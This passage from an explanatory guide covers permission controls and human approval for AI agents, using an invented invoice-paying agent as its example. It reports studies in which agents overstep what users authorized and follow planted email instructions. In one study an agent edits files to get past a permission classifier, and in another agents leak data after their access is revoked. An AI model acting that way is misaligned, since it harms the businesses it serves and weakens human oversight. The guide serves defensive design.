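2. If the filter flags the action, the model considers it again and reasons through the decision. The second answer is final.

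Most actions pass the first stage, so few have to wait for the slower second stage. The second stage reverses most of the filter's false alarms, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic measured both effects using actions from its employees' sessions and simulated attempts to leak data.

| | Legitimate actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
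| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of test cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorized. In these tests, the second stage released about 810 of every 850 legitimate actions that the filter had flagged. It also let through about 5 more of the 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be from about 9% to 30%.

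In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" some proposed code, for instance, isn't permission to overwrite its history. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, a user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous to clear a block. A user who tells the agent it can overwrite history must also say which branch (a separate line of work in a code project).

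The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or what the tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions planted in an email don't reach it. However, the classifier also lacks facts it may need. If the invoice agent tried to pay account 5521, the classifier couldn't check the account against the supplier's record, so the company would still need its policy check on payments.

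How a system handles refusals matters as much as how often they occur. By the earlier estimate, about 21% of invoice runs would have at least one false denial, so if every refusal ended the run, the clerk would find the work unfinished about one morning in five. Claude Code instead returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue, so a false denial usually requires one retry.

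Repeated refusals used to end a Claude Code run if nobody was available to take over. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This is better for an overnight job, but it also lets a confused agent continue for longer. The company should therefore set its own limit.

### Why one test found 17% missed and another 81%

The classifier did much worse on tasks with ambiguous instructions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 128 tasks in simulated computer systems. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but the system also contains similarly named jobs that the agent must leave alone.

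The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%. The overall figure combines two problems:

| Actions | Unauthorized actions allowed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
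| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Auto mode lets agents edit files in the project folder without consulting the classifier, on the grounds that developers can review and reverse such edits later. But the simulated systems kept their lists of jobs and stored data in that folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the list instead. This was probably more common in the test than it would be in practice, because the usual commands were sometimes hard to find. The current documentation still exempts most edits in the working folder. If the invoice company kept its ledger as a spreadsheet there, the agent could change any entry without a check.

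The 81% and Anthropic's 17% measure different things. Anthropic's figure comes from 52 overeager actions in its employees' real sessions. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and their 81% includes actions that the classifier never received. They say the two results don't contradict each other. Both figures count only actions that were already out of bounds, so neither is the share of all agent actions that cause harm.

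Even the narrower figure of 70.3% is far above 17%, and both are above the 11% in the tester study, where the commands were clearly dangerous. The classifier seems to do worst on actions that look ordinary and are wrong only because the user meant something else. Paying the wrong supplier would be such a mistake.

Ji and colleagues tested one model on four kinds of task in April 2026. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks, a difference of about four tasks that could easily be due to chance. The results don't show that manual approval would have done better, because the study didn't test people on the same actions. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since then.

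Some of Anthropic's other evidence for auto mode is also hard to interpret. In an outside evaluation, none of the 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all the protection came from the models.

In another comparison, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Both percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, and a model graded the harm.

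The productivity evidence is weaker still. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code project. But customers who chose auto mode may already have been the heaviest users or had the most routine work, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

Anthropic itself recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

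### What an approval prompt should show

People make better decisions when a prompt shows what an action will lead to. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). One of their scenarios is much like the invoice task. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, an approved recipient.

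Nothing in the request itself looks wrong, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the file to where its contents came from and to the user's original restriction. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of which were unsafe, using one of four types of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
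| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organizing it around the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for that difference was from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Reviewers with the last prompt were about 5 seconds faster than those with the log.

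Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were probably more alert than a clerk at work, who would seldom see an unsafe request. Hossain and colleagues also separately tested software that tracks where each file's contents came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Software should therefore block the violations it can recognize before anyone sees a prompt, so the person can concentrate on the doubtful cases.

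### A rule for human approval

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions in a fixed order. The system first blocks anything forbidden, then allows low-risk actions, and sends whatever remains to a person. It decides which actions are low-risk by asking whether someone could undo them and how much damage they could do. Adding two more questions covers the mistakes described above. An action needs a person's approval if any one of these applies:

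| Reason for asking | Needs approval | Can run without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reliably undo it | Paying a supplier | Recording a match in the ledger |
| It reaches people outside the team | Emailing a supplier about an error | Saving the email as a draft |
| A mistake would be expensive | Changing a setting that affects every customer | Changing it in a test copy |
| The user's wishes are unclear | Choosing between two invoices that might be duplicates | Listing both for the clerk |

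Some of Anthropic's customers already work roughly this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer who reviews comments to other teams before they go out, and a manager who stops the agent from sending emails or chat messages without approval. Another engineer checks every call by hand when the agent works on live systems. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, but they still review or approve some actions themselves.

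A rough calculation can help with borderline cases. A prompt is worth its cost if:

p × d × H > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer notices, H is the loss if the action goes ahead, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and the average payment is $2,500 and can't be recovered. A reviewer who catches 76% of mistakes, like the best group in Hossain and colleagues' study, saves an average of about $1.90 per prompt. If the reviewer earns $40 an hour, spending 33 seconds on each prompt costs about 37 cents. A reviewer who catches only 5% of mistakes saves about 13 cents per prompt.

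If a wrong ledger match costs $5 to correct, even the attentive reviewer saves less than half a cent. The cost of asking should also include the agent's waiting time, so a prompt may be worthwhile at 9 a.m. but not at midnight.

Once the company has decided which actions need approval, it should put those requirements in the software's settings. In Claude Code, an administrator can write an "ask" rule that forces a prompt even in auto mode, or a "deny" rule that blocks an action in every mode. Telling the agent "don't pay anyone until I've checked" is less reliable because the classifier rereads such instructions from the conversation each time, and they can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation.

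### One payment plan for the clerk

Every payment the invoice agent makes meets the first test, but 40 separate prompts would encourage the clerk to stop reading them. The agent should instead collect the payments into one plan for the clerk to approve. It can't write the plan at 6 p.m. because it doesn't yet know which invoices match the ledger, but on the overnight schedule it can have the plan ready when the clerk logs in at 9 a.m.

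The amounts and thresholds below are invented, and a company should set its own.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to check individually | 6 payments totaling $36,000, each over $5,000 or to an account that changed in the past 60 days | Approves or rejects each one |
| Routine payments | 34 payments totaling $64,000 to suppliers with unchanged bank details | Reads the list and approves it once |
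| Unresolved invoices | Possible duplicates and invoices that need a contract | Decides what to do; no payment goes out yet |

The clerk should start with the six payments that deserve the most attention, while still fresh. At 33 seconds each, they would take just over three minutes, whereas reviewing all 40 that carefully would take 22 minutes.

Each line should show the supplier, the amount, the invoice number and the last digits of the bank account. The company's software should fill these in directly from the ledger and the supplier's record, because details supplied by the agent may come from a forged email. For the six larger or unusual payments, the plan should also give the reason each is on that list, such as "bank details changed on the 3rd".

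The approval protects the company only if the software enforces it. In Claude Code, approving a plan can switch the session to auto mode, where the classifier judges the later actions. For the invoice agent, the policy check should store the approved list and refuse any payment that isn't on it. If an amount or bank account changes after approval, only that payment should go back to the clerk.

*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, and the clerk needs both options. If the clerk rejects a payment because the amount is wrong, the agent can correct it and ask again. But if the clerk suspects that the supplier is fraudulent, the agent shouldn't propose any payment to that supplier until someone has investigated.

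To check whether clerks still read the plan, the company can borrow the method from Anthropic's tester study. Every few months, it could add a fake payment with an obvious error and set the software so the payment can't run. Clerks should know such tests happen, but not when. If a clerk approves the fake payment, the company should first try shortening or clarifying the plan, since more prompts would probably make the problem worse.

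## Widening and narrowing access on evidence

An agent's first permissions are partly a guess, which a company can check after a few months against a log of what the agent used, what the services refused and what went wrong. The company can quickly learn from the log that a permission is missing, but it can take years of trouble-free work to establish that a dangerous permission is safe, and sometimes a log can't provide enough evidence.

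### How to widen access

The permissions chosen earlier are an upper limit for the first few months, and the company doesn't have to grant them all at once.

1. **Start with read-only access.** The agent reads what it needs and writes its proposed changes in a draft. A person makes the changes.
2. **Log what the policy would have refused.** Run the planned policy alongside the agent's work and record each call it would have blocked.
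3. **Sort the refusals.** Decide whether each call was needed, convenient, mistaken or hostile.
4. **Widen one permission for one resource, with an expiry date.** For example, let the agent record matches in this month's ledger for the next three runs.
5. **Compare the same measures before and after.** These are the measures of completed work, interruptions and unnecessary access described earlier.
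6. **Keep the permission or withdraw it.** If nobody decides by the expiry date, it lapses.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to do the second step on Amazon's cloud platform. The software checks every request against the trial policy but acts only on the policies already in force, and it counts the requests for which the trial policy would have changed the decision. If that count stays at zero over a representative period, enforcing the trial policy shouldn't block the agent's current work.

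The same mode can preview a wider permission. If the company writes the new permission as a trial policy, the log will show which refused calls that policy would have allowed.

A policy in log-only mode doesn't block anything, so this mode suits reads and test copies. If the company tested its payment limits this way on real payments, it would learn about a wrong payment only after the money had gone. AWS has one log-only switch for a single policy and another for the whole policy engine. The engine-wide switch turns off enforcement of every policy, including those marked as active.

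The count is only an estimate of how many refusals the agent would meet, because in log-only mode the call succeeds and the agent moves on, whereas a refused agent might retry several times or find another route. Log-only mode is still useful when a policy is imperfect. Noyan's permission classifier withheld a needed permission from about one task in five, which is too many for enforcement, but in log-only mode it could flag unusual calls for someone to examine without blocking any work.

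A person should sort the refusals, because an agent can usually produce a plausible reason for any call it made.

| Kind of refusal | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | A credit note refers to a four-month-old invoice that the agent can't open | Consider widening access |
| Convenient | The agent tries to download the whole ledger, though it can look up each entry | Keep refusing, and name the permitted route |
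| Mistaken | The agent tries to delete a ledger entry it wrongly takes for a duplicate | Keep refusing, and correct the instructions |
| Hostile | An email tells the agent to forward invoices to an outside address, and it tries | Keep refusing, and investigate |

The reviewer should trace each call back to what prompted it, because an attacker who can email the agent may be able to make it attempt the same forbidden call every day. A reviewer who only counts refusals could mistake those attempts for evidence that the agent needs the permission. Determining whether a permission is necessary or just convenient often requires testing the agent with and without that permission on a test copy.

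Changing one permission at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a change in the measures. Before the new policy takes effect, the company can also replay saved calls against it. The calls the company meant to allow should now pass, and all other decisions should stay the same. *VEPA* (2026) describes a system that revises agents' policies as they work, and treats every revision as a trade-off between fixing new failures and preserving behavior the policy already handled correctly.

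### Policies drafted from access logs

Cloud providers offer tools that compare the permissions an account holds with those it has used. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes one such tool for identity and access management (IAM). An administrator picks a period of up to 90 days, and the tool drafts a policy from the actions in the account's activity log. The administrator then adds or removes permissions and specifies which resources they cover.

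According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, the IAM recommender compares the permissions in an account's current role with those the account used in the past 90 days. It may then suggest removing the role or replacing it with a narrower one.

| | AWS policy generation | Google's IAM recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance for rare needs | The administrator adds missing permissions | A model predicts which unused permissions the account will need |
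| What it leaves out | Actions on stored data, and permission to pass a role to a service | Roles granted with a condition, and access rules outside IAM |
| Who applies the result | The administrator | The administrator |

Both tools can miss a permission that the agent rarely needs. A 90-day log covers only three runs of a monthly job. If the agent needs a permission in one run out of ten, there is a 73% chance that it won't appear in any of the three (0.9³). A permission needed once a year to close the accounts will appear in only about a quarter of 90-day logs.

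Shorter periods make this worse. AWS recommends the shortest period possible, but only because the tool then finishes faster. Google's recommender waits for 90 days of data by default. Google Cloud's *Configure role recommendation generation* explains how to cut this to 60 or 30 days for a project, though Google Cloud warns that this may make the recommendations less accurate.

AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes a related check that runs every 24 hours and always looks back 90 days, so it would report the year-end permission as unused for about nine months of every year. AWS's *Resolve IAM Access Analyzer findings* adds that the analyzer can propose a replacement policy without the unused permissions. Before accepting one, the administrator should compare it with a list of known rare events, such as the year-end close or a supplier's bankruptcy.

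Google's model is meant to fill these gaps by learning which permissions accounts tend to use together. If many accounts that use permissions A and B also use C, the model may suggest keeping C for an account that has used only A and B. It learns these patterns from across Google Cloud, so they may reflect how people and ordinary programs use permissions more than what an agent needs.

Logs can also make a permission look necessary when it isn't. Google Cloud counts a permission as used when someone opens a page that displays a setting, or when a program checks whether it has the permission. An agent that checked all its permissions at the start of each run could therefore appear to use them all. AWS's tool reviews denied calls as well as successful ones, so an administrator should check that a draft policy doesn't grant access the agent was rightly denied.

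*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. The system monitors an agent during a trial period and learns which inputs each tool normally receives and in what order the agent calls its tools. It then raises an alert or stops the agent when a call doesn't fit those patterns.

This works only if no attack occurs during the trial, because the system would learn the attacker's calls as normal. Abaev and colleagues suggest leaving out inputs that occur too rarely, or having IT staff review them. A minimum frequency might remove a single attack, but it would also remove a legitimate request that came up once. Manual review is safer because frequency alone doesn't distinguish the two.

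A system that generalizes from a short log can set permissions too narrowly or too broadly. Suppose the agent has emailed two people at one supplier. A rule that allows only those two addresses will soon block legitimate work, while a rule that allows any address at the supplier might let through a message to the wrong department. *VEPA* notes that overly permissive rules are a central concern when a system learns from sparse records.

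The recommender never suggests more access than an account already has, except for accounts that Google's own services use. The company still has to study refused requests to find missing permissions.

### How much evidence is enough

Suppose each use of a permission causes harm with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n uses without harm is (1 - p)^n. To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

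(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the harm rate. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly -3. The table applies the bound to the invoice agent, which makes 40 payments a month.

| Payments without harm | 95% upper bound | Time needed | Wrong payments at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 1 month | About 3 a month |
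| 300 | Just under 1% | 7.5 months | 1 every 2.5 months |
| 3,000 | Just under 0.1% | 6 years and 3 months | 1 every 2 years |

Whether 300 clean uses are enough depends on what the permission can do. A 1% error rate is tolerable for ledger matches, because someone can correct a wrong one for a few dollars. For payments, the same rate could cost an average of $1,000 a month.

One harmful use raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If one payment in 300 were wrong, the bound would be 1.6%, and the company would need about 475 payments in total, with no further errors, to bring it below 1%.

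These figures assume that someone notices every harm. If the company's checks catch only a share d of the harmful uses, the bound rises to about 3/(n × d), so it doubles when the checks catch half. The company should also wait before counting a payment as clean, because a supplier may take weeks to report that the money never arrived.

The formula also assumes that uses are independent, but the 40 payments in one run are not. If the company counts whole runs instead, a year of monthly runs without a failure gives an upper bound of 22% on the share of runs that go wrong.

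The calculation doesn't work for attacks, because it treats past uses as a random sample of future ones. An attacker can keep rewriting an email until one version works and then send it many times, or wait to attack until the agent has more access. A thousand clean payments in a year when nobody attacked the agent are no evidence that it would resist an attack.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) therefore accepts that a record of successful work can support a decision about reliability, but requires outside evidence for a claim about security, such as an independent audit or a test that the agent can't run on itself. It also proposes a fixed limit on permissions that good performance can't raise. For the invoice agent, changing suppliers' bank details should stay beyond that limit. In ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged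 automation*, a JumpCloud executive similarly would let an invoice agent update selected fields but require approval for changes to bank details.

A new model can make the old record irrelevant, sometimes without the company's knowledge. Noyan points out that a provider's update could change how a hosted permission classifier balances granting too much access against granting too little. A company that stores its own copy of a model can keep it fixed. The same applies to the model that runs the agent. After an update, the company should restart the count for any permission that could cause serious harm. Rerunning a few hundred saved cases on a test copy can rebuild part of the evidence in a day, but only for situations the agent has already encountered.

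A new task has much the same effect, because the agent's record with domestic invoices is weak evidence of how it will handle foreign currencies. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that an agent should lose authority when current evidence or operating conditions no longer justify it, even if the agent is still capable of the work and still has valid access.

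### When standing access is worth the risk

Standing access is permission that stays available between tasks or between steps, so the agent doesn't have to ask each time. It saves interruptions but gives errors and attacks more chances to do damage. On average, it is worth granting if:

k × c > p × L

Widening an agent's access breaks even when p, the added weekly probability of harm, equals k × c / L, where k is the number of interruptions the wider access would prevent each week, c is the cost of each interruption, and L is the loss if the harm occurs.

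Suppose an agent interrupts people 30 times a week, and each interruption takes six minutes of someone's time at $40 an hour. Each interruption costs $4, so the total is $120 a week. If the loss would be $50,000, the break-even probability is 120/50,000, or 0.24% a week, which amounts to a 12% chance of losing $50,000 at least once in a year.

The last column of this table uses the earlier formula to show how many weeks without harm are needed to bring the 95% upper bound below the break-even probability.

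| Loss if harm occurs | Break-even probability per week | Clean weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 24% | 11 |
| $5,000 | 2.4% | 124 (over 2 years) |
| $50,000 | 0.24% | 1,247 (24 years) |
| $500,000 | 0.024% | About 12,500 (240 years) |

A clean record can justify standing access when the possible loss is small, but no company can wait the 24 years that the third row requires. Reducing the possible loss is much faster. If a policy check capped the agent's spending so that the worst case was $500, less than three months of clean work would be enough. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion without the arithmetic, reserving standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks whose results are easily reversed.

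The size of the loss is usually the least certain number. A company should use the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, because the most likely loss can be far too low an estimate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an incident would cost $50,000 and a 10% chance that it would cost $1 million. Using the average of $145,000 instead of $50,000 lowers the break-even probability from 0.24% to 0.08%. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss should be stricter still, since the formula gives the same result for a rare disaster as for many small losses with the same average.

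The added probability also depends on how well the prompts work. If people approve nearly everything without reading it, as many of Anthropic's testers did, removing the prompts adds little risk. That may justify dropping a prompt, but for a dangerous permission the company should first try an automatic limit or a clearer prompt.

### When to narrow access

Withdrawing a permission should take less evidence than granting one. If the company withdraws a permission by mistake, the agent has to ask again, which costs perhaps $4. Leaving a dangerous permission in place by mistake could cost $50,000.

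| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| Someone suspects an attack or a stolen credential | Revoke access at once, then investigate |
| The agent used a permission for something outside its task | Suspend that permission until someone finds the cause |
| The model, its tools or its task changed | Return dangerous permissions to case-by-case approval until the agent passes new tests |
| The person responsible for the agent left | Suspend the agent until someone else takes over |
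| The agent didn't use a permission for three runs | Remove it unless someone can name the rare event it is for |

Software can detect some of these events and respond immediately. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends continuous checks and automatic revocation, so that access lasts only while the agent meets the required standard. The third row follows Microsoft's advice to require new approval whenever a workflow changes materially.

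Access from a pilot project is especially likely to outlast its purpose. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent broad read access because its first job only involves reading. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team grants broader write access than intended and never revisits it. In other cases, a team grants administrator access to get a pilot working and doesn't cut it back once the agent succeeds. Microsoft gives no figures for how often this happens, but teams have a clear incentive to leave the access in place, because reducing it could break a working system.

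Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots in his company's research had not been used since they were created, though their credentials still worked. Token Security has a commercial interest in the problem, and its sample may not be typical.

An expiry date on every pilot permission would have removed much of this access automatically. A company can also give the pilot its own account and close that account when the pilot ends. The production agent then starts with only the permissions that proved necessary in the pilot. Reviewers should also look for dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading confidential files and sending outside email.

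Agents may continue earlier work after a company has changed their limits. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents protect private information when the groups they work in change. In 96 invented scenarios, someone joined or left a group, people gained or lost a role, groups merged or split, or two groups started or stopped sharing information. The agent received reliable notice of the change, then had to finish ordinary work while other participants tried to obtain something they weren't allowed to have.

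In one scenario, an agent receives notice that Liam is no longer in a budget group. Liam then claims that the agent's user already approved copying from her private financial records into a shared file. The agent should refuse to copy anything, because any earlier approval depended on his membership.

Chen and colleagues ran the 96 scenarios on 13 combinations of agent software and model, for 1,248 runs in total. The agents disclosed protected information in 60% of the runs. The rate was lowest, at 47%, in scenarios where someone had just left a group. The researchers also sorted 795 security failures by the earliest mistake that explained each one.

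| Mistake | Share of failures | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow carryover | 29.9% | Continued an earlier job, transaction or remembered plan |
| Excess permission | 25.5% | Treated closer collaboration as permission to share everything |
| Provenance confusion | 25.2% | Trusted restricted content because it came from a familiar source |
| Failed revocation | 19.4% | Acted on a permission that no longer applied |

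These are shares of failures, so the shares of all runs are lower. Workflow carryover accounts for about 238 failures, or 19% of all runs. Every scenario also included an attempt to extract information, so agents doing ordinary work would probably fail less often.

The agents could still open the protected files after the rules changed, so the test shows what happens when a company relies on the agent to respect a new limit. A written reminder did not reliably prevent disclosures. With the reminder, the agent program OpenClaw disclosed information in 59% of the benchmark's 208 scenarios, down from 83% without it. Hermes, another program running the same model, disclosed information in 96% of scenarios with or without the reminder.

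Revoking the agent's credentials would stop it from opening the files again, but the agent might still have copies in its memory or an unfinished job based on them. After narrowing access, the company should cancel queued jobs, delete saved notes that contain the restricted information, and start the agent in a new session. The service should also refuse delayed actions that rely on the old permission, as Zhu and Wang recommend.

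### Three reviews of the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice agent has been working for several months with its first set of permissions. All the figures below are invented.

The company first reviews the agent's access to old invoices. The agent can read only this month's and last month's invoices, and in its first three runs the invoice store rejected 27 calls for older ones. The company finds that 21 of these calls were needed because a supplier's credit note or correction referred to the older invoice. The other six were convenient but not needed, since the ledger already contained the answer. For the next three runs, the company lets the agent read invoices up to six months old.

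| Average per run | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refused calls for older invoices | 9 | 1 |
| Invoices left for the clerk to finish | 7 | 1 |
| Months of invoices the agent can read | 2 | 6 |

At $4 per invoice, the change saves $24 a month. If a leak of the older invoices would cost $12,000, the permission is worth keeping as long as it raises the monthly chance of a leak by less than 0.2 percentage points. Three clean runs are too few to show that the increase is that small. The agent's lack of permission to send mail is better evidence, because it leaves a planted instruction few ways to get an invoice out of the company. The company judges the added risk low enough and renews the permission for a year.

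After six runs and 240 payments without a known error, the clerk's manager proposes letting the agent make routine payments without approval. Approving the payment plan takes the clerk about ten minutes a month and costs $6.70. Even if the company could lose no more than one average payment of $2,500, removing approval would be worthwhile only if it raised the monthly risk of that loss by less than 0.27 percentage points. Six clean runs are too few to show this, since they are compatible with a monthly risk as high as 39%.

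The record also comes from months in which the clerk checked the plan, so it measures how well the agent and the clerk work together, not how well the agent would do alone. The company keeps the approval step, which causes almost no waiting because the plan is ready when the clerk arrives.

In the ninth month, someone discovers that the agent can still open the shared drive that holds the suppliers' contracts. The company had tested the drive before launch and decided to leave it off the list, but nobody removed the key from the agent's configuration file. The key never expires, and calls that use it bypass the policy check.

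According to the drive's log, the agent opened contracts for 22 invoices in its latest run. To check whether it needs them, the company reruns the month on a test copy without the drive. The agent resolves 19 of the 22 invoices using the ledger or the supplier's messages, and leaves only three unresolved. A tool that drafts policies from past use would have counted the contracts as necessary for all 22.

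The company revokes the key, deletes the contract terms from the agent's saved notes and cancels a queued job that relied on them. It then starts a new session and has the agent try to open a contract, to confirm that it no longer can. The clerk will settle the three remaining invoices by hand, which should take about 18 minutes a month.
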